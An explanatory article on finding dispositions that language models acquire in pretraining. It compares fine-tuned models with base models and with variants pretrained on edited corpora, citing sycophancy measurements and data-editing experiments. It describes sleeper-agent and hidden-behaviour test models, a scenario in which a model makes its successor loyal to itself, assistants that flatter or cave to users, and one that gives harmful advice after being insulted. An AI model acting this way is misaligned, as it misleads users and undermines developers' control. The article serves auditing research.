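# Comparing Language Models with Different Pretraining Data to Find Dispositions Acquired in Pretraining

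## What does comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model leave out?

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Pretraining ends with a shorter stage called midtraining, which uses data, such as mathematics or code, that developers have selected for a purpose. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and, usually, reinforcement learning or a related method that favours some answers over others.

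Auditors often compare an assistant with its base model, because any difference between the two arose during post-training. This comparison misses tendencies that the base model already had, since both models share them. Comparing the assistant with a model pretrained on different text but post-trained in the same way might reveal those tendencies.

The training stages differ greatly in size. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo models, so their stages can be compared. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining and another 50 to 100 billion for a stage that extends the model to long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion for post-training, less than one percent of the total. The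 difference in time is smaller. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days to train up to the base model and about 9 days to post-train, including several runs of each post-training stage to choose settings. Commercial models follow the same outline. Anthropic says it pretrained its Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) on large, diverse datasets and then put it through substantial post-training.

The boundaries between training stages are not clear-cut. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) found no standard definition of midtraining, so in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* they define it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes specialised data into general text. The Olmo team put instructions and worked reasoning into its midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training. A base model may therefore have had some training in answering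 like an assistant before anyone fine-tunes it. It makes sense to count midtraining text as part of the pretraining corpus, because the base model has learned from both.

Auditors look for dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as flattering users or choosing to avoid shutdown. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) distinguish tests of disposition from tests of capability, which measure what a model can do. They point out that either kind of test detects only what its author designed it to measure.

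Model diffing, a response to that weakness, means finding what differs between two models, in behaviour or in internal representations, without deciding beforehand what the difference will be. The name comes from software, where a programmer reviews an update by reading only the changed lines, and *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) made the name popular. Kempf and colleagues collected both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model describe the recurring differences. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that writes its own prompts and checks its own guesses. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of internal features for both models and shows which features each model uses.

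### Why auditors start from the base model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) note that most diffing of internal representations has compared a fine-tuned model with its own base. The base model already exists, so this comparison doesn't require a second pretraining run. The two models also share an architecture, a vocabulary, and the pretrained weights from which fine-tuning starts, so few things besides fine-tuning could explain a difference between them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier research finding that fine-tuned models stay remarkably close to their pretrained weights, and that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing capabilities rather than creating new ones.

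Comparing the two models also works, at least on test models with a known peculiarity. In *Narrow Finetuning*, an automated investigator that could see how the models' activations differed on the first few tokens of random web text was over 30 times better at naming specific details of the fine-tuning than one that could only chat with the models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase, and found that about 90 percent of the features exclusive to one model concerned that behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports substantial gains on some of the 56 test models in a benchmark called AuditBench, though one of its methods stayed near the baseline on models that had learned their behaviour from transcripts. These results may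 overstate how well comparison works on ordinary post-training because, as *Narrow Finetuning* warns, training on a narrow topic leaves unusually clear traces.

Many worrying behaviours arise in post-training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a real post-training pipeline in which direct preference optimization (training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers) transferred excessive agreement with users from teacher models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints of open models. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained one.

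The method assumes that the reference model can be trusted. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the auditor to an editor who checks a new edition of an encyclopedia by reading only the new entries. That is sensible if the editor trusts the old edition. A previous release that passed its safety tests may deserve such trust. There is less reason to trust a base model, because nobody has read the trillions of tokens it was trained on, and coming earlier does not make it safe.

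### Two invented examples

Some notation makes the gap exact. Let B be the rate at which a model shows some behaviour on a fixed set of prompts, and write it B(P,F), where P is the pretraining corpus and F the post-training. The rate for the base model is then B(P,none). Let P′ be a deliberately changed corpus, for instance one from which the developers have removed flattering dialogue (or, in some experiments, text about AI). A model that they train on P′ by the same recipe is a pretraining variant. Three quantities matter:

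- Fine-tuning diff = B(P,F) − B(P,none)
- Pretraining contrast = B(P,F) − B(P′,F)
- Interaction = [B(P,F) − B(P,none)] − [B(P′,F) − B(P′,none)]

The interaction measures how far the effect of post-training depends on the corpus. If post-training adds the same amount whichever corpus came before it, the interaction is zero. Rearranging the definitions gives

Pretraining contrast = [B(P,none) − B(P′,none)] + interaction

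so a contrast between two finished assistants can come from a gap that already separated their base models, from a difference in how those base models respond to identical post-training, or from both. The rates in this table are invented, and chosen so that each source appears alone.

| Rate of flattery (invented) | Inherited | Amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, B(P,none) | 30% | 5% |
| Fine-tuned model, B(P,F) | 30% | 30% |
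| Variant's base model, B(P′,none) | 10% | 5% |
| Fine-tuned variant, B(P′,F) | 10% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning diff | 0 points | 25 points |
| Pretraining contrast | 20 points | 20 points |
| Interaction | 0 points | 20 points |

In the inherited example, an auditor who subtracts the base model's flattery rate from the assistant's gets zero. This correctly measures what post-training changed, but the assistant still flatters users three times as often as it would have after pretraining on the other corpus.

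In the amplified example, the same auditor measures a 25-point increase and attributes it to post-training. This is partly right, since the rate would have stayed at 5 percent without post-training. But identical post-training raises the variant's rate by only 5 points, so the other 20 depend on the pretraining data. A developer who compared only the fine-tuned model with its base would rewrite the fine-tuning data and might never consider the pretraining corpus.

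When the base rates differ, the interaction depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose, in another invented example, that post-training raises one model's rate from 10 to 20 percent and another's from 30 to 49 percent. The increases are 10 and 19 percentage points, but both multiply the odds by about 2.25, so there is no interaction on the odds scale. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, use log-odds when they compare models question by question, because the same push changes a probability less when it is already close to zero or one. The amplified example still shows an interaction on the odds scale, because the odds of flattery rise about eightfold in one model and about twofold in its variant.

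### Three ways to be misled

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model leaves out any disposition they share, and a more sensitive diffing tool would not recover it. Google DeepMind's agent starts from the null hypothesis that the two models are identical, and its makers count any finding on identical models as a false positive. That is the correct standard for a diffing tool, but it rules out any report of shared behaviour. A crosscoder does retain information about what the models share. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that some of its features carry similar weight in both models, while others carry almost all their weight in one. Auditors search for differences among the exclusive features and among shared features that the models use differently. A flattery feature that both models use in the same way would be in the crosscoder's dictionary, but nothing would flag it. One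 dictionary that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained has about 131,000 features, so finding such a feature by browsing would be impractical.

Real models show partial cancellation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, at successive checkpoints of three open models. In separate tests, they counted how often a model abandons a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user pushes back, how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and how often it soothes or shields the user when giving advice. The table gives the base model's score, the final model's score and the difference.

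| Sycophancy, base → final (%) | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way to pushback | 65.9 → 42.6 (−23.3) | 78.4 → 67.9 (−10.5) | 59.0 → 45.7 (−13.3) |
| Sides with stated opinion | 71.4 → 91.7 (+20.3) | 71.6 → 93.5 (+21.9) | 72.1 → 93.5 (+21.4) |
| Soothes or shields in advice | 41.2 → 74.5 (+33.3) | 52.9 → 86.8 (+33.9) | 47.5 → 74.0 (+26.5) |

On the opinion test, a model indifferent to the user would score 50. The base models score 21 or 22 points above that, and later training adds another 20 to 22, so subtracting the base model's score removes about half of the lean toward the user. One component of the advice test, accepting the premise of a loaded statement, was high in the base models and stayed roughly level in most of them after later training, which is close to the inherited example. On the pushback test, the final models gave way less often than their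 base models, so an auditor who saw only the differences would report an improvement, even though the final models still gave way 43 to 68 percent of the time.

The base models' scores are less reliable than the others. Yang and colleagues filtered out more malformed answers from base models, and on the advice test they gave these models a plain question-and-answer prompt instead of the chat format. A base model that reads a user's biography and then picks the matching opinion may also be continuing the biography in character, which is not quite the same as deferring to the user.

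The multiple-choice experiments of Yao and colleagues, who read the models' answer probabilities directly, give firmer evidence of inheritance. They inserted a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a question and measured how much it reduced the model's lead for its own answer. The sentence had an effect on every base model, and the order of influence among sources was the same in each base model as in its post-trained versions, with a professor counting for more than an unreliable stranger. Their method also shows why simply counting how often answers change can mislead. An answer changes only if the effect of the user's claim exceeds the model's initial lead. Post-training tends to enlarge that lead, so a model can change its answer less often than its base did while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

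Even when a fine-tuned model differs little from its base model on average, the two can differ greatly on particular questions, so the ordinary comparison can find more effects of post-training if it is done in detail. Huang and Cai followed 741 checkpoints of 30 open model lineages. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then had the user disagree. From base to final model, the rate at which disagreement overturned the verdict changed modestly, by a median of 11 percentage points in either direction, but the questions on which a model yielded changed a great deal. In six models studied closely, the base model's pattern explained at most 15 percent of the variation left after accounting for behaviour without pressure, while the pattern at the checkpoint after preference training explained 85 to 98 percent.

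The choice of checkpoint can lead researchers to credit a disposition to the wrong training stage. SmolLM3 gave way to pushback 65.9 percent of the time as a base model, 24.5 percent after midtraining, and 53.4 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to have lowered the rate by 12.5 points if the comparison is with the base model, but it raised the rate by 28.9 points from the checkpoint just before it. Huang and Cai found that during OLMo 3 7B's midtraining, the extra share of verdicts overturned by an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, just as instruction data entered the mix. Anyone whose reference checkpoint predates that rise would attribute it to post-training.

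No choice of checkpoint along a single training run can settle the amplified example. Yao and colleagues found that the habit of giving in to a user's objection was largely absent before post-training. (Huang and Cai, using planted verdicts and moral questions, found it before post-training in most lineages, so even this starting point depends on the test.) We would see a low rate in the base model and a high rate in the assistant whether post-training instills the habit regardless of the corpus or needs something in the corpus to build on. The habit appeared in models from several developers with different corpora, which is some evidence that the corpus doesn't matter, but those corpora probably overlap and the post-training also differed. Deciding between the two explanations requires measuring B(P′,F), which can't be done by following one model through its stages.

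Examining the models' internals does not remove this limitation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that attributing a fine-tuned model's features to the fine-tuning itself is a challenge for diffing. Anthropic says its tool identifies features exclusive to one model but does not determine where they came from.

A pretraining difference can also stay hidden until further training. Suppose two finished assistants, one from each corpus, and their base models all have the 5 percent rates in the amplified column. A customer then fine-tunes both assistants on the same new data, and their rates rise to 30 and 10 percent. Before the customer's training, both the fine-tuning diff and the pretraining contrast were zero.

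If two models differ only in how they would respond to more training, better prompts won't reveal the difference, so an auditor has to train both models further and measure them again. Better prompts can help when a behaviour already exists but the auditor's prompts fail to trigger it. For example, Kempf and colleagues tested a model that had been trained to assume its user is female. Neither of their methods detected the assumption, largely because few of the real user prompts could elicit it. Better prompts might have exposed it.

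## How can a reference model be built that differs only in its pretraining data?

To measure B(P′,F), researchers need a second model pretrained on a changed corpus and then given the same post-training. They can choose among four kinds of reference model.

| Reference model | Held fixed | Cost | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant trained from scratch | Architecture, vocabulary, recipe, initial random weights, order of the unedited text | A second full pretraining run | The edited text, wherever it came in pretraining, changed the behaviour |
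| Late branch | Everything up to the checkpoint, then the recipe and the order of the unedited text | The part of the run after the checkpoint | Text that the model read after the checkpoint changed the behaviour |
| Seed replicate | Corpus and recipe | A full run, or nothing if the developer has published one | A gap of this size can arise without any change of text |
| Model from another family | The test and, if researchers redo it, the post-training | No pretraining | Models from another developer do or don't share the disposition, for whatever reason |

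The cost of training a variant from scratch depends mostly on the model's size. In November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmicro, a family of five small base models. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, pretraining the smallest, with 275 million parameters, takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, and pretraining the largest, with 2.7 billion, takes about a week on 16 such machines. A university group could afford several variants of the smallest. Outsiders can also repeat larger runs if the developer has published enough. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* how a team from Google and Ai2 retrained Olmo 3 7B from scratch with different software and chips, and matched the original on held-out metrics. The team aimed only to reproduce the model, but the same procedure with an edited corpus would produce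 a variant.

A late branch saves compute by reusing the early part of a run. Redoing the last 7 percent of the largest Olmicro model's training would take about eight machine-days instead of 112. But the two models then share all their training data from before the checkpoint. If both were trained on flattering dialogue for the first 93 percent of the run, removing it from the rest may change little, even if the corpus as a whole made the model flatter people. Finding no difference between the models is therefore weak evidence that this kind of text has no effect.

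Late branches would instead overstate the effect of the changed data if models gave extra weight to whatever they read last. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) tested for such an effect on memorisation in a suite of 16 models from the research group EleutherAI and found none. The passages that a model could recite came about equally from every part of its training. This is only mildly reassuring, because reciting a passage is different from acquiring a disposition.

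A seed replicate uses the same corpus, so it can't show what any text did, but it gives an idea of how far apart two models can end up by chance. A gap credited to text ought to be larger than that. Some partial replicates already exist. According to the code repository for Ai2's *OLMo*, the developers ran the last stage of OLMo 2's 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models three times each, with the 50 billion tokens in a different order each time. The PolyPythias project trained complete replicates of small Pythia models.

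A model from another family differs in almost everything. Biderman and colleagues point out that comparing models trained on two different datasets changes many possible explanatory factors at once. If Olmo 3 flatters users and a Pythia model doesn't, the reason could be the corpus, the architecture, or the midtraining that Pythia models didn't have. Such a comparison can suggest a hypothesis to test with a variant or a late branch.

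### What should replace the text?

When researchers remove text from a corpus, they usually train the model on other text in its place. Saying that the removed text caused a behaviour therefore means that training on it, rather than on its replacement, caused the behaviour. The conclusion could change if researchers used a different replacement.

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer generalized this idea in *Contrastive Causation* (2005), where he argues that causation relates four things: one event rather than an alternative causes one outcome rather than another. Christopher Hitchcock had earlier used the example of moderate smoking, which raises the risk of lung cancer compared with not smoking but lowers it compared with heavy smoking. Whether moderate smoking is harmful or protective therefore depends on the alternative. Other philosophers hold that causation relates only two things, cause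 and effect, and that the contrast is part of how people explain events. An experimenter need not settle this dispute, because the experiment compares two particular corpora on either view.

Suppose a corpus contains many dialogues in which an adviser praises a weak business plan. The simplest edit is to delete them, but the model would then train on less text, or repeat other text more often to make up the total. The Pythia suite is an example of the second case. Biderman and colleagues trained each of eight model sizes twice, once on the Pile corpus and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. The copy had only 207 billion tokens, so the models went through it about one and a half times to reach the usual 300 billion. Any difference between the two versions of a model is therefore the effect of training on near-duplicates instead of repeating about half of the cleaned corpus.

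Resampling fills the gap with other documents from the same corpus. The total amount of text stays the same, but the variant is trained on fewer dialogues and less text about business, among other side effects. If it flatters users less, the reason may be that it was trained on less dialogue of any kind. A researcher can reduce this problem by drawing the new documents from other dialogues about business.

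Neutral rewriting keeps each dialogue and changes only the adviser's reply, from praise to a plain assessment. This gives the narrowest contrast because topic, format and length stay roughly constant. Rewriting at a useful scale requires a language model, and that model's style will appear in every edited document. One remedy is to have the same model paraphrase the flattering replies in the original corpus, so that both corpora share its style. Deciding what counts as neutral is harder, because a plain assessment of a weak plan is already critical.

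Text of opposite content, in which the adviser harshly criticizes the plan, gives the widest contrast and so the best chance of detecting any effect. But it combines the effect of adding flattering text with the effect of adding hostile text. Suppose an assistant flatters users 30 percent of the time after training on the original dialogues, 22 percent after neutral ones and 10 percent after hostile ones. Relative to the neutral corpus, the flattering text raised the rate by 8 points and the hostile text lowered it by 12. A researcher who had trained only the two extreme models would see a 20-point difference and couldn't tell whether the flattering text had caused all of it.

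The best replacement depends on what someone wants to know. A developer who plans to filter flattery out of a corpus will probably fill the gap with more ordinary text, so they can use resampling to predict the plan's effect. Someone who wants to know whether the flattery itself matters, apart from the dialogues that contained it, needs to rewrite those dialogues without it.

### The Pythia pronoun experiment

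Biderman and colleagues ran an early experiment with opposite content. They took Pythia models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and went back to a checkpoint with 21 billion tokens, or 7 percent, of training left. They also loaded the optimiser state, the record of recent updates that the training algorithm uses to calculate the next ones. Then they trained each model on the same text in the same order as before, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They repeated the experiment on the 1.4-billion-parameter model over the last 21 percent of training.

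They tested the models on WinoBias, a benchmark of sentences about people in various occupations, by checking whether each model gave the more stereotyped pronoun a higher probability. The edit reduced stereotyped answers at every model size, and the largest model switched from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. Scores on a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, also moved away from the stereotypes, but they fluctuated a lot during training, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models or the benchmark caused this. The edit hardly changed the models' general language ability.

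This is good evidence that text from the last 7 percent of training can shift an association that a model has had plenty of time to learn. The reversal in the largest model also shows why the choice of replacement matters. The researchers replaced a mostly masculine set of pronouns with a feminine set rather than a balanced one, so the experiment doesn't show what a balanced corpus would have done.

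### Retraining OLMo 2 on edited text

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, turned this kind of experiment into a general method and tried it on the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo 2. They first studied how the models learn simple facts, such as that Athens is the capital of Greece. The method works as follows.

1. Choose test items on which the model shows the behaviour. The researchers used a set of facts called ParaRel and picked those that a model first got right at a particular checkpoint. To exclude lucky guesses, they required the model to keep getting the fact right up to step 10,000 (1B) or 30,000 (7B).
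2. Match documents to those items. They searched the text that the model had read just before that checkpoint for documents containing both names, such as "Greece" and "Athens".
3. Edit the matched documents. They replaced each one with an unrelated document from the next stretch of the corpus. In over 96 percent of cases the new document had exactly as many tokens as the old one, so the surrounding text stayed in place.
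4. Restart from the previous checkpoint. They loaded the weights and the optimiser state, kept the original learning-rate schedule, and trained through the edited text for 500 steps (1B) or 150 steps (7B).
5. Compare the result with a model retrained on the unedited text. The researchers tested both models on the chosen facts and on control items, which were all the other facts in the set. They trained each version five times, because even identical reruns gave different results (as Ai2 also found when it repeated the start of the 1B model's training for *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*).

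The control items show whether an edit made the model worse at everything. Such a decline would also lower accuracy on the chosen facts, and the researchers might wrongly attribute that drop to the missing documents. The scores on the control items barely moved.

When the researchers removed the documents that contained both names, accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline, the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer for that type of fact. They then removed every document that mentioned either name. This lowered accuracy to the baseline, but it meant replacing 17 to 44 percent of the documents in that stretch of text, compared with 0.5 to 4.7 percent for the narrower edit. When they moved relevant documents to an earlier point in training, the models got more of the facts right early, though still not all of them.

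Nadkarni and colleagues also tried replacing documents with ones that expressed the same type of fact about a different pair of names, rather than with unrelated documents. For example, a document about one country's capital might be replaced with one about another's. The effect was similar, so it is unlikely that the models did worse merely because they had read less about capitals in general.

Many questions don't contain a suitable pair of names, so for three multiple-choice tests, the researchers ranked documents with two search methods. One matches keywords, and the other uses a neural network to compare meaning. They replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question with low-ranked ones. The table gives accuracy on the questions that the model had learned by that checkpoint, averaged over three runs.

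| Accuracy (%) | Unedited text | Keyword matches removed | Meaning matches removed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1B | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| SciQ, 1B | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| MMLU, 7B | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
| SciQ, 7B | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

Every removal lowered accuracy, but always by less than half. The model may have learned part of the answer from text it read before the restart, or pieced it together from several documents, none of which contains it alone. The search methods may also have missed relevant documents. The researchers had GPT-5 read a sample of the matched documents, and it judged that only 10 to 61 percent, depending on the test and the method, contained enough information to answer the question. Many of the matches were therefore poor,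 but this check doesn't measure how many good documents the searches missed, which is the figure that would explain the remaining accuracy. In exploratory runs, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made little difference.

Nadkarni and colleagues say a property of the data has a causal effect if changing it in a controlled way measurably changes the behaviour. It needn't be the only cause, and the behaviour needn't disappear. That definition suits work on dispositions, where the relevant documents are probably harder to match. A researcher can search for "Athens", but no keyword picks out the documents that teach a model to flatter people. The corpus may be responsible even if the model still flatters users after someone has removed the obvious examples.

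The researchers' second study, on gender bias, comes closer to examining a disposition. They used the WinoBias sentences again, but asked the model which of two people a pronoun referred to. They selected sentence pairs in which the model got the stereotyped version right and the other version wrong. Then they found training documents that mentioned the occupations in those pairs and replaced pronouns that fitted the stereotype with ones that didn't, changing "he" to "she" for some occupations and "she" to "he" for others. This was more selective than the Pythia edit, which changed pronouns in one direction everywhere. It was still fairly crude, because the researchers changed every such pronoun in a document, whether or not it referred to the person with that occupation.

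The swap changed less than one percent of the tokens and reduced bias in both models for both kinds of stereotype. The 1B model started with more bias and lost more of it. The samples were small, with 82 and 91 sentence pairs for the 1B model and 29 and 18 for the 7B model, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

These experiments cover a tiny part of pretraining. For the 7B model, 150 steps come to about 0.6 billion tokens, less than 0.02% of its main pretraining stage. The edits also came very early, at step 2,000 or 3,000 of more than 900,000. A model that missed a fact at that point would have had many later chances to learn it, so the results show the immediate effect of training on a text, not what remains at the end of pretraining. The Pythia experiment doesn't have this weakness because it ran to the end of pretraining, but it can't show what the same edit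 would have done earlier.

Neither team post-trained its models, so both measured B(P,none) − B(P′,none), the gap between base models (or unfinished ones, for OLMo 2). They did not measure how much the difference in pretraining data changes finished assistants.

### What Pythia and OLMo make public

Most developers publish too little for outsiders to repeat such work. PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean summary of Ai2's technical report, notes that most recent small models are released as final weights, without the training data or intermediate checkpoints. Anyone can test and post-train a model from its final weights, which is enough to compare model families but not to make a late branch.

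A reference model that branches off late in pretraining has to start from an intermediate checkpoint. Pythia has 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 models, including ten from the first 512 steps. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports thousands for OLMo 2, and Olmicro has 1,707 across its five sizes and three training stages. Most Olmicro checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a researcher can start shortly before the text they want to change and avoid retraining on a long stretch of unchanged data.

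Researchers need the training data to find and edit the relevant documents. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, which is public. Ai2 publishes the Olmicro data, and Ettinger and colleagues say that the Olmo 3 release includes every datapoint from every stage.

The order of the data matters almost as much. Without it, a researcher couldn't identify the text a model was trained on between two checkpoints. The original and the variant would also be trained on their unedited documents in different orders, which would be a second difference between them. EleutherAI provides a script that reproduces the exact contents of each batch of Pythia's training. *OLMo* (2024), the report on Ai2's first OLMo models, describes tools that do the same, and Nadkarni and colleagues replayed OLMo 2's text in its original order. Ai2 has released Olmicro's training code and data, which should be enough to recover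 the order.

The optimiser state allows a run to continue as if it had never stopped. Biderman and colleagues used it for their pronoun experiment, but their paper doesn't list it among what they released. According to PyTorchKR, Ai2 has released it for Olmicro. A researcher who has only the weights can still make a fair comparison by restarting training twice, once with the edited text and once with the original. The restart then disrupts both models in the same way, although neither exactly continues the developer's run.

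Ai2 designed Olmicro to make it easier to restart training from the beginning of a stage. Olmo 3 carries its optimiser state from each stage of training to the next. According to PyTorchKR, Olmicro's developers instead lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of each stage and began the next from the weights alone, with a fresh optimiser. Researchers can therefore begin midtraining from any pretraining checkpoint using Ai2's procedure, and they do not need a saved optimiser state to build a variant that differs only in its midtraining text.

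Olmicro is also a better subject than Pythia for questions about assistants. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, whereas the largest Olmicro model performs about as well as other strong open base models of its size. But, as PyTorchKR points out, the Olmicro release includes neither post-trained models nor post-training code, so anyone who wants to measure a full pretraining contrast has to supply the post-training. For OLMo 2, Ai2 has published the post-training code and data too.

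## Does text about AI in the pretraining corpus change how a model says it would act?

The web holds a great deal of writing about AI that turns on people, from science fiction to technical papers on deception. A language model reads much of it in pretraining, and in post-training it learns to answer as an AI. The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, which Alex Turner put forward in a 2025 essay, is that models behave worse because they have read that AIs behave badly. (Misaligned behaviour means acting against what developers and users intend, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.)

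Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models on corpora with different content about AI, then gave every model the same post-training. They measured the models before and after post-training, so their results include B(P′,F), the rate missing from the Pythia and OLMo 2 experiments.

They set out to change what they call the alignment prior, the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when someone conditions it to act as a particular persona. One base model can therefore have many alignment priors, and the one for "an AI assistant" may differ from the one for a ship's captain. Text about AI should mostly affect the prior for the AI assistant.

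### Four models and 4,174 questions

Each of the four main models has 6.9 billion parameters. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and midtraining used another 50 billion tokens, including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the test format. Training one model from start to finish cost about $35,000.

The unfiltered model was trained on the unmodified corpus. For the filtered model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents. They removed any document that contained certain terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models". They removed others only if they contained both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "manipulates" or "dangerous". The researchers tuned the list on 529 hand-labelled documents. They wanted it to catch all 230 that showed AIs or other non-human minds in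 conflict with people, while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. It flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining text and 7.9 percent of the midtraining text. Many of those documents were harmless, since "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common triggers. The researchers replaced the removed documents with random ones from the rest of the corpus, so the filtered model was trained on some text twice.

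The other two models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the data (5 billion tokens in pretraining and half a billion in midtraining). Language models wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. In each document, an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the misaligned action in the documents for one model and the aligned action in those for the other. Each document also explains why the AI rejected the alternative.

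The test consists of 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. The researchers generated matching synthetic documents for the 2,671 questions drawn from blogs, essays, podcasts and the forecast *AI 2027*, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions come from a textbook, and no synthetic documents were based on them.

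To check that the intended answers were clear, the researchers gave the questions to GPT-5.2. It chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The questions therefore clearly separate aligned from misaligned answers, but a capable model can easily tell which answer the testers would approve of.

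These are the rates at which the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Misaligned choices, base models (%) | Unfiltered | Filtered | Misaligned text added | Aligned text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with matching documents | 45 | 31 | 51 | 9 |
| Held-out questions | 40 | 22 | 40 | 6 |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points on the matched questions and 18 on the held-out ones. Adding aligned text lowered it much further on both sets. Adding misaligned text raised it by only 6 points on the matched questions and made no difference on the held-out ones.

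### What can a rate of 45 percent mean?

Tice and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because small models often favour whichever option comes first. A model that always picks the first option therefore scores exactly 50 percent, and a model that guesses scores 50 percent on average. Both the unfiltered model and the one with added misaligned text score close to 50 percent.

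Suppose a model answers a share *b* of the questions by position or by guessing, and chooses the misaligned action on a share *m* of the rest. Its score is then

Score = 50% × b + m × (1 − b)

A score of 45 percent could equally come from a model that never guesses and picks the misaligned action on 45 percent of the questions, or from one that guesses on 90 percent of them and picks the aligned action on the rest. Low scores are more informative. A model that scores 9 percent can be guessing on at most 18 percent of the questions, so it must be choosing the aligned action because of its content on most of them.

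Position bias alone probably doesn't explain the high scores. With most prompts, the base models picked the first option between 40 and 60 percent of the time, a net bias on at most about a fifth of the questions. But the unfiltered model had the strongest bias, and a model can guess without favouring a position.

The 45 percent is thus poor evidence that ordinary web text makes a model prefer misbehaviour, since it might only show that the model had no strong expectation about what an AI would do. The rise to 51 percent is equally ambiguous, because a model that became more confused would also move toward 50 percent. The filtered model's 31 percent does suggest that removing the text, or adding what replaced it, made the model favour the aligned answer more.

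Stories about people may also shape how a model acts as an assistant, and a blocklist aimed at AI leaves most of them in place. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on benign stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9 percent. In further experiments, the assistant adopted traits more readily from characters who resembled it, such as helpful ones. Because the paper fine-tuned a finished assistant, its results don't show how much such stories matter in pretraining, where they are mixed with hundreds of billions of other tokens. But they suggest that "text about AI" is too narrow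 a category for the text that affects how an assistant acts.

### After identical post-training

Tice and colleagues post-trained all four models on data from Olmo 3's recipe, using supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then direct preference optimization. They tested the resulting models under several system prompts. The table shows results for "You are an AI assistant", the prompt closest to the wording they used for the base models, with each model's change from its base model in brackets.

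| Misaligned choices after post-training (%) | Unfiltered | Filtered | Misaligned text added | Aligned text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with matching documents | 41.0 (−3.7) | 31.4 (+0.5) | 26.8 (−24.0) | 12.4 (+3.2) |
| Held-out questions | 38.8 (−0.8) | 25.7 (+4.0) | 19.1 (−21.0) | 9.6 (+3.7) |

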